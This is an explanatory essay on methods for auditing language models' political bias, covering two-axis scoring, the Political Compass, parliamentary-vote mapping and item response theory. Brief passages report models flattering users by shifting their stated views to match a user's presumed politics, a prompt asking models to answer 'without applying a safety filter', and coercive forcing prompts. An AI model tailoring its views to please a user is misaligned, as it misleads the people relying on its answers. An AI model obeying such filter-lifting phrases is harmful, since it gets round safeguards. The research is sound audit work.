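A researcher has to score a language model's economic and cultural answers separately before they can tell whether it combines its opinions in the American or the Hungarian way. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) describe a method simple enough to work through by hand. They chose two dimensions because of Carmines and colleagues' work on American voters. They also adopted Converse's idea that an ideology has to be consistent, so by their definition a model that argues for both sides of every question has no bias, even if each answer is one-sided.

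### From statements to coded answers

The method starts with 89 statements from two sources, the Political Compass Test and the joint questionnaire of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. The Compass has 62 statements, so if Faulborn and colleagues used all of them, the other 27 came from the questionnaire. They included the Compass because many earlier studies had relied on it, but they don't regard it as a scientific instrument. Its makers have published little about how they wrote the statements or whom they tested them on. One statement is about astrology, and the wording of some others pushes people towards an answer.

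Two of the researchers then labelled every statement by hand as economic or cultural, and decided whether agreeing with it was left-wing or right-wing. For example, "Government should take more responsibility to ensure that everyone is provided for" is economic, and agreeing with it is left-wing. The two labellers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.77 on left versus right and 0.76 on economic versus cultural. If both used left and right about equally often, they would agree half the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.77 would mean they agreed on 0.5 + 0.77 × 0.5, or about 88 percent of the statements. That is respectable, but it means they disagreed on the left–right label for about ten of the 89 statements.

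GPT-4 then wrote two more versions of each statement, one with the same meaning in different words and one expressing the political opposite. One of the researchers checked all 178 new versions and had GPT-4 redo two of them. Agreeing with the opposite version counts as disagreeing with the original, so if a model agrees with both, the answers cancel out. Since GPT-4 was also one of the models being tested, Faulborn and colleagues repeated the exercise with versions written by Llama 3.1. They call the differences negligible. Of the 18 they report, 16 were smaller than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, but two Falcon models' scores on the reworded statements differed by about 0.15.

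Each model received every version in ten different prompts. One prompt asked for a rating from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), and another contained only the statement. Four asked for a response or an opinion, with or without "please", and two asked whether the statement was true. The last two addressed the model by name or told it that an opinion would make the user really happy. Each model answered each prompt three times, so the 11 models gave 89 × 3 × 10 × 3 × 11 = 88,110 answers in total.

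The eleven models date from 2023 and early 2024 and include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and nine open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Four are base models and seven are instruction-tuned.

A smaller language model, which Faulborn and colleagues call the stance classifier, sorted the free-text answers into agree, disagree, neutral and unrelated. An off-the-shelf version did this badly, so one of the researchers coded 1,320 answers by hand and the team trained the classifier on them. They tested it on 264 other answers, which two of them had coded independently (kappa 0.68) before resolving their disagreements. The classifier gives a confidence for each label, and the team removed every answer with a confidence below 0.9. This removed about a third of the data and left roughly 59,000 answers.

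The classifier's F1 score was 0.93 on the 182 of 264 test answers that passed this threshold. An F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms. The 0.93 leaves out the other 82 answers, which were harder to classify.

### From answers to two scores

Take the statements for which agreeing is the right-wing answer, and let *A*, *D* and *N* be the numbers of answers that agree, disagree and are neutral. Unrelated answers don't count. The model's right bias is the share of answers that agree minus the share that disagree:

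right bias = (*A* − *D*) / (*A* + *D* + *N*)

The left bias is the same calculation for the left-wing statements. The score is half the difference between the two:

score = (right bias − left bias) / 2

The score runs from −1, when every answer is left-wing, to +1, when every answer is right-wing. Faulborn and colleagues calculate it separately for the economic and cultural statements.

Here is an invented model that has answered ten statements of each kind:

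| Scale | Statements | Agree | Disagree | Neutral | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Left-wing | 2 | 6 | 2 | −0.4 |
| Economic | Right-wing | 7 | 1 | 2 | +0.6 |
| Cultural | Left-wing | 7 | 1 | 2 | +0.6 |
| Cultural | Right-wing | 2 | 6 | 2 | −0.4 |

Its economic score is (0.6 − (−0.4)) / 2 = +0.5, and its cultural score is (−0.4 − 0.6) / 2 = −0.5. These scores put it in the libertarian quadrant, but merging them into one would place it exactly in the middle.

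Counting the right-wing and left-wing answers directly makes the economic score easier to interpret. The model gave 13 right-wing answers (it disagreed with six left-wing statements and agreed with seven right-wing ones), 3 left-wing answers and 4 neutral ones. The difference of 10, divided by 20 answers, is again 0.5. This shortcut works when there are equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing statements.

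A model that agrees with everything has a left bias of 1 and a right bias of 1, so its score is (1 − 1) / 2 = 0. The score is still 0 if the questionnaire contains 15 left-wing statements and only 5 right-wing ones, because each bias is a share of the answers to that side's statements. A simple count of answers would make the same model look 75 percent left-wing.

That protection matters for models as well as for people. Researchers put survey respondents' habit of agreeing with nearly anything at around 10 percent. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for the same habit and found that in English they tend to answer "no". Rewording a neutral choice between two options as a yes-or-no question made the models choose the second option, now "no", 31 to 203 percent more often. Four of the five models also said "no" more often when asked whether they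 disagreed, even though "no" then meant that they agreed. Braun's questions were about legal texts, so the habit may be weaker or stronger with political statements.

The formula cancels the effect of such a habit if it is equally strong on both sides. If a tendency to say no turned two of the invented model's agreements into disagreements in every row of the table, its economic biases would fall from −0.4 and +0.6 to −0.8 and +0.2, and half the difference would still be 0.5. But if the habit affected only strongly worded statements, and most of those were on one side, some distortion would remain in the score.

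As with voters, a middle score can come from balanced opinions, neutrality or random answers, and here also from agreeing with everything. An auditor can identify a model that agrees with everything from its two biases before the subtraction, because both are 1. Both are near zero for neutral or random answers, and also for balanced opinions if these are mixed within each side. To distinguish these three cases, the auditor would have to look at the share of neutral answers and at whether the model gives the same answer twice. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which tests models on the Political Compass, hypothesises that the smallest models often land near the centre because they barely respond to the content of the statements, not because they are centrists.

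Discarding the answers that the classifier was unsure about could also distort the scores, because hedged answers may well be harder to classify than blunt ones. Suppose a model gives ten answers to right-wing statements, five agreeing, one disagreeing and four hedging. Its right bias is (5 − 1) / 10 = 0.4. Discarding three of the hedged answers raises the bias to 4/7, or about 0.57, which makes the model look more committed than it is.

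### Results for the models of 2023 and 2024

None of the 11 models was clearly on the right. The base models had total scores around zero, and in all three open families the instruction-tuned versions were further left. Larger versions of the tuned Llama and Falcon models scored about the same as smaller ones. GPT-4 was close to the centre, while GPT-3.5 leaned considerably left. Even the models that leaned most strongly were only in the middle of the quadrant that is left on both scales, and Faulborn and colleagues conclude that none of them is extremist.

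It is hard to judge whether a score on this scale is "extremist" because the scale, like Drutman's, has an absolute midpoint. A score of −0.5 with no neutral answers means the model gave three left-wing answers for every right-wing one, but whether that is unusual depends on how voters would answer the same 89 statements.

Some base models had different economic and cultural scores, but the uncertainty around those scores was large. Faulborn and colleagues estimated it by bootstrapping, which means they resampled the data at random 10,000 times and measured how much the score varied. Base models often went off topic or gave answers that the classifier couldn't confidently label, so they had fewer usable answers. A base model that answers incoherently also scores about zero, so part of the apparent shift from the centre to the left after tuning may come from the model gaining a consistent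 position.

The economic and cultural scores of the instruction-tuned models differed negligibly. This supports the one-number view for those models, which resembled consistent American liberals in this respect. However, Faulborn and colleagues had to calculate both scores to learn this, and the result covers only seven models, which companies have since replaced.

In a newer study with less clear-cut results, Sakhawat and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of two Llama 3 models. To avoid rambling answers, they recorded the permitted answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. They used the Political Compass Test and SapplyValues, another online quiz, which has separate axes for authority and cultural progressivism. Negative scores are left-wing on both tests' economic axes and libertarian on the Compass's social axis, while positive scores on the progressivism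 axis are progressive.

| Axis | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 8B, tuned | Llama 3 70B, base | Llama 3 70B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compass, economic | −0.62 | −0.99 | −0.49 | −4.24 |
| SapplyValues, economic | −2.00 | −3.00 | +2.33 | −1.67 |
| Compass, social | −4.62 | −1.33 | −4.31 | −2.72 |
| SapplyValues, progressivism | 0.00 | +2.19 | −3.12 | +2.81 |

The tuned versions are further left on economics in all four comparisons. On the social scale, the result depends on the quiz. Both models become more progressive on SapplyValues but less libertarian on the Compass. One possible reason is that the two base models have almost the same Compass coordinates, despite their very different sizes. This would be expected if both chose the same answer option nearly every time, and the Compass's scoring did not place such a model at the centre. A researcher who had used only the Compass would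 have concluded that tuning moves economic and social positions in opposite directions.

The finding that no model is clearly on the right has held up better. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through role-played conversations and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, slightly to the right, but its scores over 20 scenarios had a standard deviation of about 31. The standard error of its average is 31 / √20, or about 7, so the average can't be statistically distinguished from zero.

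### Two questionnaires, two rankings

The scores depended partly on which set of statements Faulborn and colleagues used. They ranked the 11 models once by their scores on the Political Compass statements and once by their scores on the World Values Survey statements. They then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.6 for the cultural scale and 0.71 for the economic scale.

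Eleven models make 55 pairs. If there were no ties, the tau of 0.6 for culture means that 44 pairs were in the same order on both questionnaires and 11 were reversed, since (44 − 11) / 55 = 0.6. The tau of 0.71 for economics means that 47 were in the same order and 8 were reversed. For a random pair of these models, the two questionnaires will therefore order the two models differently about one time in five on culture and one time in seven on economics.

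The Compass statements made GPT-3.5 look further left than the survey statements did. They also gave more extreme cultural scores to the 13-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 and to both Mistral models. Faulborn and colleagues say that the Compass "exaggerates" the bias of these models. That word assumes that the survey statements give the true answer, for which their better documentation is a reason but not a proof. There are also fewer of them. If the 27 survey statements are split evenly, each score depends on only 13 or 14, however many ways there are of asking about each one. (The Compass figures here also differ from the coordinates that the website returns, because Faulborn and colleagues count every statement equally and the website uses its own weights.)

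Faulborn and colleagues illustrate this with two statements about government help. GPT-3.5 agreed with a Compass statement that people who can work but refuse to shouldn't expect society's support, which counts as right-wing. It also agreed with the survey statement that government should do more to provide for everyone, which counts as left-wing. They attribute the difference to framing. The example shows how much a single statement can matter, but it doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 looked further left overall on the Compass, because here the Compass statement drew the right-wing answer. The two answers are also compatible, since plenty of people want a generous welfare state with a work requirement.

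Economic scores also agreed more closely across questionnaires than social scores did in Sakhawat and colleagues' data. Across their models, the Compass's economic axis correlated at 0.92 and 0.91 with the economic axes of two other quizzes. Its social axis correlated at 0.72 with SapplyValues's progressivism axis, but at only 0.03 with its authority axis. For language models, the Compass's social axis therefore seems to work more like a cultural scale than like the libertarian–authoritarian scale it is meant to be. Auditors comparing cultural scores between studies need to check which questionnaire each study used, though this matters less for economic scores.

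### The effect of wording

The choice among the ten prompts affected base models most. The smaller Llama 2 base model leaned moderately left when the prompt asked for its opinion, and strongly right when the prompt asked it to "please respond". The tuned version leaned left with the second prompt.

Instruction-tuned models were steadier. None of the prompts moved them over to the right, although GPT-3.5's lean varied a good deal in size and was mostly larger when the prompt included a question or instruction. Asking for a rating from 1 to 5 gave erratic results, moving the smaller tuned Falcon model to the right and giving the larger tuned Llama 2 model its most left-wing score. For eight of the 11 models, the rating prompt's score was far from the other prompts' average. Faulborn and colleagues therefore recommend using several wordings and asking for free-text answers, since most users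 don't ask a chatbot for a number.

Sakhawat and colleagues found much smaller effects from phrasing when they gave seven newer models, including Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2, three quizzes with ten equivalent phrasings. On the five axes they list, differences between models accounted for 90 to 98 percent of the variance in scores, and phrasing accounted for 0.4 to 1.7 percent. If we take square roots to convert variance to points on the scale, even the largest phrasing effect is only about a seventh of the typical difference between models.

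The two studies disagree less than they seem to. The models that changed sides with the prompt in the older study were base models, whereas all seven in the newer study are instruction-tuned. The phrasing percentage also measures only whether a given wording pushes all the models in the same direction. If "please respond" moves one model right and another left, that effect is counted in the remaining variation, along with random noise. The remaining variation was between 1.5 and 8 percent, and it was largest for cultural progressivism. Wording is therefore a minor problem when comparing current chatbots with each other, though a somewhat larger one on the cultural scale.

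### Labelling the "strong leader" statement

Adding more answers and more wordings can't correct a statement that has the wrong label. For example, one World Values Survey statement says it is good to have "a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections". Under the labelling scheme, agreement with it must count as either left-wing or right-wing, and as either economic or cultural. It would probably be labelled right-wing and cultural.

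*American Values, Democracy, and the 'Strong Leader' Problem* (2016) reproduces the survey's original wording, which asks people to rate several political systems, from very good to very bad, as ways of governing the country. The survey doesn't treat the strong leader question as a left–right one. Dictators have come from both the left and the right, and a communist who wants a vanguard party to rule without elections could rate the strong leader highly.

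Some evidence supports the right-wing label. Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) asked about rule by a strong leader and rule by the military. In most of the 18 countries where it also asked about ideology, people on the right were more likely than others to approve of at least one of these. In South Korea, 49 percent of people on the right did, compared with 28 percent on the left. *Who Is Open to Authoritarian Governance within Western Democracies?* (2020) found that cultural conservatism was consistently associated with openness to authoritarian rule in 14 Western democracies. But in half of them, the people most open to it were culturally conservative and economically left-wing, which is the populist combination.

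The American figures in the Democracy Fund Voter Study Group's *Follow the Leader* (2018) show how badly the label fits some groups. The report uses Drutman's economic and cultural indexes and gives the share of each group that thought a strong leader would be good:

| Group | Approve of a strong leader |
|---|---|
| Populists | 52% |
| Libertarians | 28% |
| Consistent conservatives | 19% |
| Consistent liberals | 4% |

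Among economically left-wing people, the cultural label works very well, since 52 percent of the culturally right-wing approve and only 4 percent of the culturally left-wing do. Among economically right-wing people the label is backwards, since libertarians approve more often than conservatives, though the data include few libertarians. Overall, self-described conservatives approve more often than liberals (30 percent versus 13 percent), but most conservatives still give the answer that would count as left-wing.

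The label also depends on the year. According to the Democracy Fund Voter Study Group, 23 percent of American Democrats and 21 percent of Republicans favoured a strong leader in 1995, and Democrats remained more favourable in the next three surveys, up to 2011. By 2017, with Donald Trump in office, 30 percent of Republicans and 19 percent of Democrats approved. On a similar question, about a strong leader who "bends the rules", the party with higher approval has since changed twice. Good Authority's *More Republicans now support “strong leaders” who “bend the rules”* (2026) reports that more Democrats than Republicans approved in 2023, under Joe Biden, and that Republican approval then rose by about 34 points to 58 percent in 2025, under Trump. Someone who labelled the statement by which party's voters agree with it would have had to relabel it each time.

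This statement can distort a model's score because a chatbot may well reject dictatorship whatever it answers about abortion or immigration. The political opposite that GPT-4 wrote for the statement praises a democratic leader who works with parliament and answers to the people through elections. Many ordinary conservatives would agree with that too, so agreement is a poor sign of left-wing views. Suppose a cultural scale has ten right-wing statements, and two of them are about strong leaders and army rule, which the World Values Survey also covers. A model that rejects both and is balanced on everything else has a right bias of −0.2 and a cultural score of −0.1, so it appears to lean slightly to the cultural left only because it rejects undemocratic rule.

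This could also affect the finding that instruction-tuned models have nearly equal economic and cultural scores. If a few statements of this kind pull every tuned model's cultural score to the left, some of those models may be further left on economics than on culture, and the labels would hide the gap. The two labellers' agreement of 0.77 can't rule this out, because two people who share a convention will agree whether or not it is sound. Researchers could check by recalculating both scores without the statements about systems of government and without the ten or so on which the labellers disagreed. Faulborn and colleagues have published their data and code, so this wouldn't require asking a model any new questions.

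## Scores from the Political Compass Test and from parliamentary votes

The Political Compass website doesn't publish the weights behind its coordinates, so researchers who report them usually can't tell how much each answer contributed. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc and colleagues reverse-engineered the weights. Instead of using the quiz, other researchers have had models vote on real parliamentary motions or used a statistical method from educational testing.

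### The hidden weights

Debevc and colleagues filled in the quiz 372 times with random answers and recorded the two coordinates that the website returned, each between −10 and +10. A coordinate is a weighted sum of the answers, so a linear regression can recover the weights. They fitted the regression on 322 of the completed quizzes and predicted the coordinates of the other 50 with a typical error of about 0.003 points.

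Eighteen statements affect only the economic coordinate and 43 affect only the social one. The remaining statement, about restricting multinationals that create monopolies, affects neither. When Debevc and colleagues changed the answer to it on the website, both coordinates stayed the same.

Switching from one extreme answer to the other moves the economic coordinate by an average of 1.11 points per economic statement and the social coordinate by 0.47 points per social statement. Multiplying each average by the number of statements on its axis gives about 20 points, the full length of the axis. Each economic answer has to count for more because there are fewer economic statements.

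This makes the economic coordinate noisier. The variance of a sum of independent answers grows with the sum of their squared weights, which is about 22 for the economic axis (18 × 1.11²) and 9.5 for the social axis (43 × 0.47²). With the exact weights, random answering gives a variance of 3.91 on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social one, a ratio of 2.5. The economic standard deviation is about 2 points, and a model that answered at random would land more than 2 points from the centre on nearly one run in three, so an economic score of −2 from a single run is weak evidence that a model leans left.

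### Three hundred ways of asking

Debevc and colleagues gave the quiz to eight instruction-tuned models, four sizes each of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, to see how much the method of asking matters. They varied the language, the introduction, the wording and placement of the instruction, and the labels and order of the answer options. In some runs they also gave the model a political role and varied the role's description. With a role, there are 134,400 possible combinations, so they sampled 300 in a way that used each variant about equally often, with each of the 14 languages appearing about 21 times.

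For each statement, they took the probability that the model assigned to each of the four options and calculated the average coordinate those probabilities imply, rather than recording a single answer. This removes the random variation in individual answers. Always taking the most likely answer would also remove it, but Debevc and colleagues found that this makes the result more sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

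Language had one of the largest effects, often shifting a coordinate by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian could shift it about as much as French or German, so a shortage of training text doesn't obviously explain the effect. Instruction wording, option labels and option order also changed the results.

Letting a model write before choosing an option could matter more. When the Qwen models reasoned at length first, they scored 1.91 points further left and 1.54 points more libertarian than when they chose directly. When they answered in ordinary chat, their scores shifted the same way by about 0.7 points on each axis, but these estimates are too uncertain to rule out no effect. Both comparisons rest on only 12 matching prompts per model.

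One introduction told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In chat, it moved every tested version towards the authoritarian end, by 0.6 to 3.1 points. Statements about racial superiority, the efficiency of one-party states and astrology had some of the largest increases in agreement. The astrology result suggests that the models had become more willing to agree with statements in general, and that the Compass partly counts this as authoritarianism.

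### The problem with forcing a choice

The Political Compass Test offers four answers to each statement, none of them neutral. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that 10 of the 12 earlier studies using the test on language models had pushed the models to pick one of the four. When they tested ten models without that pressure, four never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant, a Mistral model, gave one to only 76 percent of the statements.

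Of 100 sampled invalid answers, 63 gave arguments for both sides, 22 argued for one side and only 6 refused to answer. Forcing a choice therefore often turns a balanced answer into a partisan one. Röttger and colleagues tried forcing prompts of increasing severity, up to a claim that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 mostly complied with them, but GPT-4 hardly ever did.

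Small changes in wording also changed the scores. Asking Mistral how it "perceives" a statement, instead of asking for its "perspective", moved its score from −3.6 to −6.0 on the economic axis and from −5.2 to −3.5 on the social one. This shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's 2020 chart.

Röttger and colleagues then asked the models to give their opinions in blog posts, podcasts and similar formats, still requiring a clear stance. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement. About two thirds of the changes on economic statements were towards the right, and most of those on social statements were towards the libertarian end. Because all the switches were towards disagreement, the multiple-choice format had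 probably encouraged agreement, so at least some of the shift may have little to do with politics.

These models are long out of date, and Sakhawat and colleagues found that newer ones give much more consistent answers when prompts are rephrased. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that fixed choices lose nuance but defends the Compass as a consistent and practical way to compare many models. That defence is reasonable for ranking models that all receive the same prompts, but less convincing for claims about where any one model stands.

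Newer models can still change their answers depending on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) scored six models on the Compass statements from −2 (left) to +2 (right). All six leaned left by default. When the prompt introduced the user as a conservative Republican, GPT-5's score moved from −1.07 to +0.47, and four of the other five models also ended up right of centre. Introducing the user as a progressive Democrat made little difference on a separate set of Pew survey questions, although models that already lean left have less room to move further left.

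Törnberg and Schimmel think models treat a bare questionnaire as coming from an academic who expects left-leaning answers. The models were given 30 highly partisan Pew questions and asked which answer the user wanted. When the prompt didn't say who the user was, they chose the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time. Introducing the user as an academic auditor barely changed the results. This fits their explanation, but the same thing would happen if mentioning an academic had no effect.

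### Why a central score need not mean moderation

Some models favour whichever option comes first, or a particular label such as "A", regardless of the statement. Debevc and colleagues therefore reversed the order of the answers in some prompts, the labels in others, and both in others. A model that follows only positions or labels will then agree and disagree equally often, so its average score will be at the centre of the map.

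Without this precaution, a model that always picks the first option scores 0 on the economic axis but 4.36 points from the centre on the social one. Agreement counts towards the left on nine economic statements and towards the right on the other nine, so the effects cancel. On the social axis, agreement counts in one direction on 31 statements and in the other on 12, leaving 19 that are not cancelled. Each of these moves the score by about half of 0.47 points, or 0.235, so together they move it by about 4.5 points, close to the actual 4.36.

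Reordering the answer options prevents a false lean, but it also gives a model that ignores the statements the same coordinates as a centrist. To tell them apart, Debevc and colleagues took the most likely answer to each statement and counted how many were "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", and how many pointed towards the economic left or the libertarian end. Random answering would give 50 percent on every measure.

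| Gemma 3 model | Strong answers, economic | Left-wing answers, economic | Strong answers, social | Libertarian answers, social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 79% | 50% | 78% | 50% |
| 27 billion parameters | 61% | 71% | 57% | 70% |
| 27 billion, told to be centrist | 21% | 64% | 26% | 71% |

The smallest model scores near the centre of the map because its answers pointed in both directions equally often, even though it chose one of the strong options nearly four times out of five. The largest Gemma model, when told to be centrist, gave much milder answers but mostly kept to the same side. Milder answers also bring a score closer to the centre, and here the shift can fairly be called moderation. The coordinates alone don't show whether a model gave mild answers or strong ones that cancelled out.

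Even when a model does respond to the statements, its score must be interpreted with care. The centre of the Compass, like Drutman's midpoint, isn't an average voter's position. As far as Debevc and colleagues know, the test's statements and weights haven't changed substantially since it appeared.

### The authoritarian left

Debevc and colleagues also asked the models to play a political role from each quadrant. The larger models' scores could change a lot. The economic score of Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters went from −2.73 to +6.94 when it played a supporter of laissez-faire, and to −7.42 when it played a Marxist.

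The "Authoritarian-Left" role worked only on the economic axis. Without the smallest model, whose answers had no detectable direction, an average of 74 percent of economic answers pointed left. Only 48 percent of social answers pointed towards the authoritarian end, slightly below the 50 percent expected by chance. The largest Gemma model reached 53 percent in this role but 81 percent when asked to play the authoritarian right, so it was able to give authoritarian answers.

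A search for explicit refusals found them in only 0.04 percent of the models' written answers to social statements in this role, so refusals don't explain the failure. The largest Gemma model, for example, rejected a statement about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality and class solidarity, and rejected "an eye for an eye" in favour of rehabilitation. The Compass scores both answers as libertarian.

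A committed communist might well give the same answers while supporting a one-party state. The test may therefore be partly at fault, since Sakhawat and colleagues' correlations suggest that its social axis measures cultural views more than attitudes to authority. Debevc and colleagues also consider gaps in the training data and the effects of later training, but their experiment can't separate these explanations. Whatever the cause, researchers who use such a role to imitate economically left, culturally right voters may get left-wing answers on economics and no clear position on culture.

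### Voting on parliamentary motions

In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) replaced quiz statements with motions on which real parties had voted. They collected 2,701 motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They removed the introductions, which often contain persuasive language, and asked each model to vote for or against what remained. On the Spanish motions, models could also abstain. The models were mostly small or old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B.

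To turn thousands of votes into two coordinates, Chen and colleagues looked for a formula that predicts the Chapel Hill experts' ratings from the parties' votes. The experts have rated most of the parties on the economic scale and on GAL–TAN. An ordinary regression would have too many weights to estimate because there are far more motions than parties, so the researchers used partial least squares. This method first compresses the votes into a few combinations chosen for how well they track the expert ratings, then predicts the ratings from those combinations.

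Here is an invented formula with only two motions, where a vote for counts as +1 and a vote against as −1:

economic position = 5 − 2 × (vote on higher benefits) + 1 × (vote on lower company tax)

A party that supports higher benefits and opposes the tax cut scores 5 − 2 − 1 = 2, well to the left on the 0–10 scale. A party that votes the opposite way scores 8. A model that supports both motions scores 4. The real formulas use many more votes, and Chen and colleagues fitted them only to parties, then applied them unchanged to models.

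The method was tested by leaving out one party at a time and predicting its position from the others. The predictions accounted for between 81 and 97 percent of the variation in the expert ratings. This is good evidence that the formula works for parties, but weaker evidence that it works for models, which don't have coalition partners or party discipline and may combine votes in ways no party does.

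The models' positions differed between countries:

| Country | Economic position | Position on GAL–TAN | Nearby parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | About 4–6 | About 5–6 | Economically, D66, GL-PvdA and Volt; culturally, DENK, ChristenUnie and CDA |
| Norway | Slightly further left | Closer to GAL | Labour, the Socialist Left, the Red Party and the Greens |
| Spain | Slightly further right | Similar to the other two countries | PSOE, ERC and Junts |

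The Dutch result doesn't fit the cultural part of Chen and colleagues' summary, which describes the models as centre-left and culturally progressive in all three countries. The progressive Dutch parties score about 1 or 2 on GAL–TAN, several points from the models, which are closer to moderate or mildly traditional parties. On a single scale, it would be easy to miss this and group the models with the Dutch progressives.

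A simpler measure, how often each model voted the same way as each party, gives a different impression. Chen and colleagues found that the models agreed often with left-wing and green Dutch parties and least often with the far-right PVV and FvD. The difference may arise because the models vote with the left on many motions but inconsistently on those that best separate GAL from TAN. In the invented formula, a model that votes at random averages 5, whatever the motions are about. Inconsistent voting could similarly pull a model's GAL–TAN score towards the middle.

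Real parties still make the scores much easier to interpret. A Compass score of −3 has no obvious political meaning, but a Dutch reader can understand a model's position if it is near D66 on economics and CDA on culture. If the motions favour one side, this affects the parties too, and the formula accounts for it. Some parties are also in the middle of the map, so a reader can check whether a "central" model votes as those parties do.

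Wording also affects how models vote. Chen and colleagues found that rephrasing the instruction changed some votes, mainly in smaller models, but hardly moved the overall positions. Naming the party behind a motion had a clearer political effect. Most models supported the same motion less often when the prompt attributed it to a right-wing party, and GPT-4o mini did this consistently in all three countries. A map made from anonymous motions doesn't show this bias.

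### Declining to answer and holding a middle position

Both methods described so far make models take sides. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) separately measured how often a model takes a side and which side it takes. They used item response theory, which test designers developed to estimate students' ability from exams in which some questions are harder or more informative than others.

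They put 105 statements on economic and social topics to GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 3.2 model, 105 times each. They also trained a liberal and a conservative version of both models as reference points. Another language model sorted the free-text answers into strongly agree, agree, disagree, strongly disagree and "prefer not to answer".

The first stage estimates how likely a model is to decline each statement:

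P(decline) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's general tendency to decline, β is the tendency at which a model would decline this statement half the time, and α is how sharply the statement separates models that decline from models that answer. If θ is one unit above β, the chance of declining is 88 percent for a statement with an α of 2, but only 62 percent for one with an α of 0.5. The method therefore gives more weight to statements with a higher α, while a simple average weights all statements equally.

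The second stage uses only the answers in which the model took a side. It estimates a new θ for the model's left–right position and gives each statement its own thresholds between neighbouring answers. Moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" can then be a larger step on abortion than on healthcare.

The original models declined far more often than the versions trained to be partisan:

| Model | Original | Liberal version | Conservative version |
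|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.6% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.0% | 3.5% | 12.6% |

When the original models did take sides, their scores fell between those of the two partisan versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that earlier studies exaggerated the models' bias by forcing them to answer. The refusal rates support the point about forcing, but the left–right scores are less informative, because two deliberately partisan models can be so far apart that even a model with a clear lean falls between them. GPT-3.5's score also comes from only about 820 of its 11,025 answers, and the statements it took sides on may not be typical.

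Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out a middle option. In surveys, people choose "neither agree nor disagree" when they hold a moderate opinion, but also when they are unsure, don't understand the question or don't want to reveal their view. Treating a refusal as a middle answer would give a model that never discusses abortion the same score as one that supports a compromise on it.

Their solution separates a model that rarely answers from one whose answers average out near the middle. It is worse at recognising a moderate answer to a single statement. An answer that gives both sides equal weight fits none of the four agree or disagree categories, so it probably ends up under "prefer not to answer". In Röttger and colleagues' sample, such answers were about ten times as common as refusals. A separate category for balanced answers would help.

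The study also produces only one left–right score, although its statements cover both economic and social topics. Wachter and colleagues say that two scales make sense for the United States but leave them for future work. They trained their reference models to be generally liberal or generally conservative, which makes the models' economic and social answers more likely to align and makes one scale look more adequate than it may be. The two statements that best separated left from right were both economic, one on state-funded healthcare and one on whether the free market gives businesses enough reason to serve the greater good. To produce two scores, a researcher would need to fit the second stage separately for economic and social statements, preferably with some libertarian and populist reference models.

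### Validity, noise and the centre

The parliamentary method has the best evidence of validity, because its formula can predict the expert ratings of parties that weren't used to fit it. The Compass has no comparable check, and knowing its exact weights doesn't show that they are good. So far, the main evidence for the item response method is that it can distinguish models its designers trained to differ.

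A quiz score may also be a poor guide to how a model responds to a concrete proposal. Barmettler compared eight models' answers to a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire with their votes on 48 real referenda. The models generally agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire, but five of the eight agreed most with the centrist party Die Mitte on the referenda. A model's questionnaire position didn't predict which side it favoured in the referenda, although eight fairly similar models are too few to rule out a relationship.

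Each method has a different source of noise. For the Compass, averaging over hundreds of prompts removes most of the random variation, but the economic score still depends on the same 18 statements. The parliamentary method uses thousands of motions, but it learns its formula from only 9 to 15 parties per country, and adding motions can't make up for having so few parties. Item response theory can reduce the influence of uninformative statements, but it has few answers to analyze when a model declines nine times out of ten.

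The methods also treat the same habits differently:

| Model's habit | Compass, with options reordered | Parliamentary votes | Item response theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees or disagrees at random | At the centre | At a point set by the formula | Near the middle, with few refusals |
| Always agrees | Off centre on the social axis | Depends on the motions | Probably near the middle |
| Prefers not to take sides | Has to choose | Has to choose, except in Spain | High refusal score |
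| Always mildly left-wing | Slightly left | Same as strongly left-wing | Slightly left |

Parliamentary votes can't distinguish mild from strong support because a vote for a motion counts the same in both cases. Item response theory can, but it may still place a model that agrees with everything near the middle, since 53 of the 105 statements count as left-wing and 52 as right-wing. An auditor who finds a model near the centre can check for most of the habits that could produce this result by also reporting how often the model declined to answer, how often it chose a strong answer, and whether it reversed its answer when the statement was reversed.

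## What is lost when the two scores are merged

Once a model's economic and cultural scores are combined into one number, the two scores cannot be recovered from it. How much information is lost depends on how far apart the scores are and on how many questions of each kind the questionnaire contains.

### Cancellation

The invented model from the worked example scores +0.5 on economics and −0.5 on culture, so its aggregate score is 0. A model that stayed neutral on every statement would also score 0, but users would soon notice the difference, because the first model takes a side on 32 of the 40 statements.

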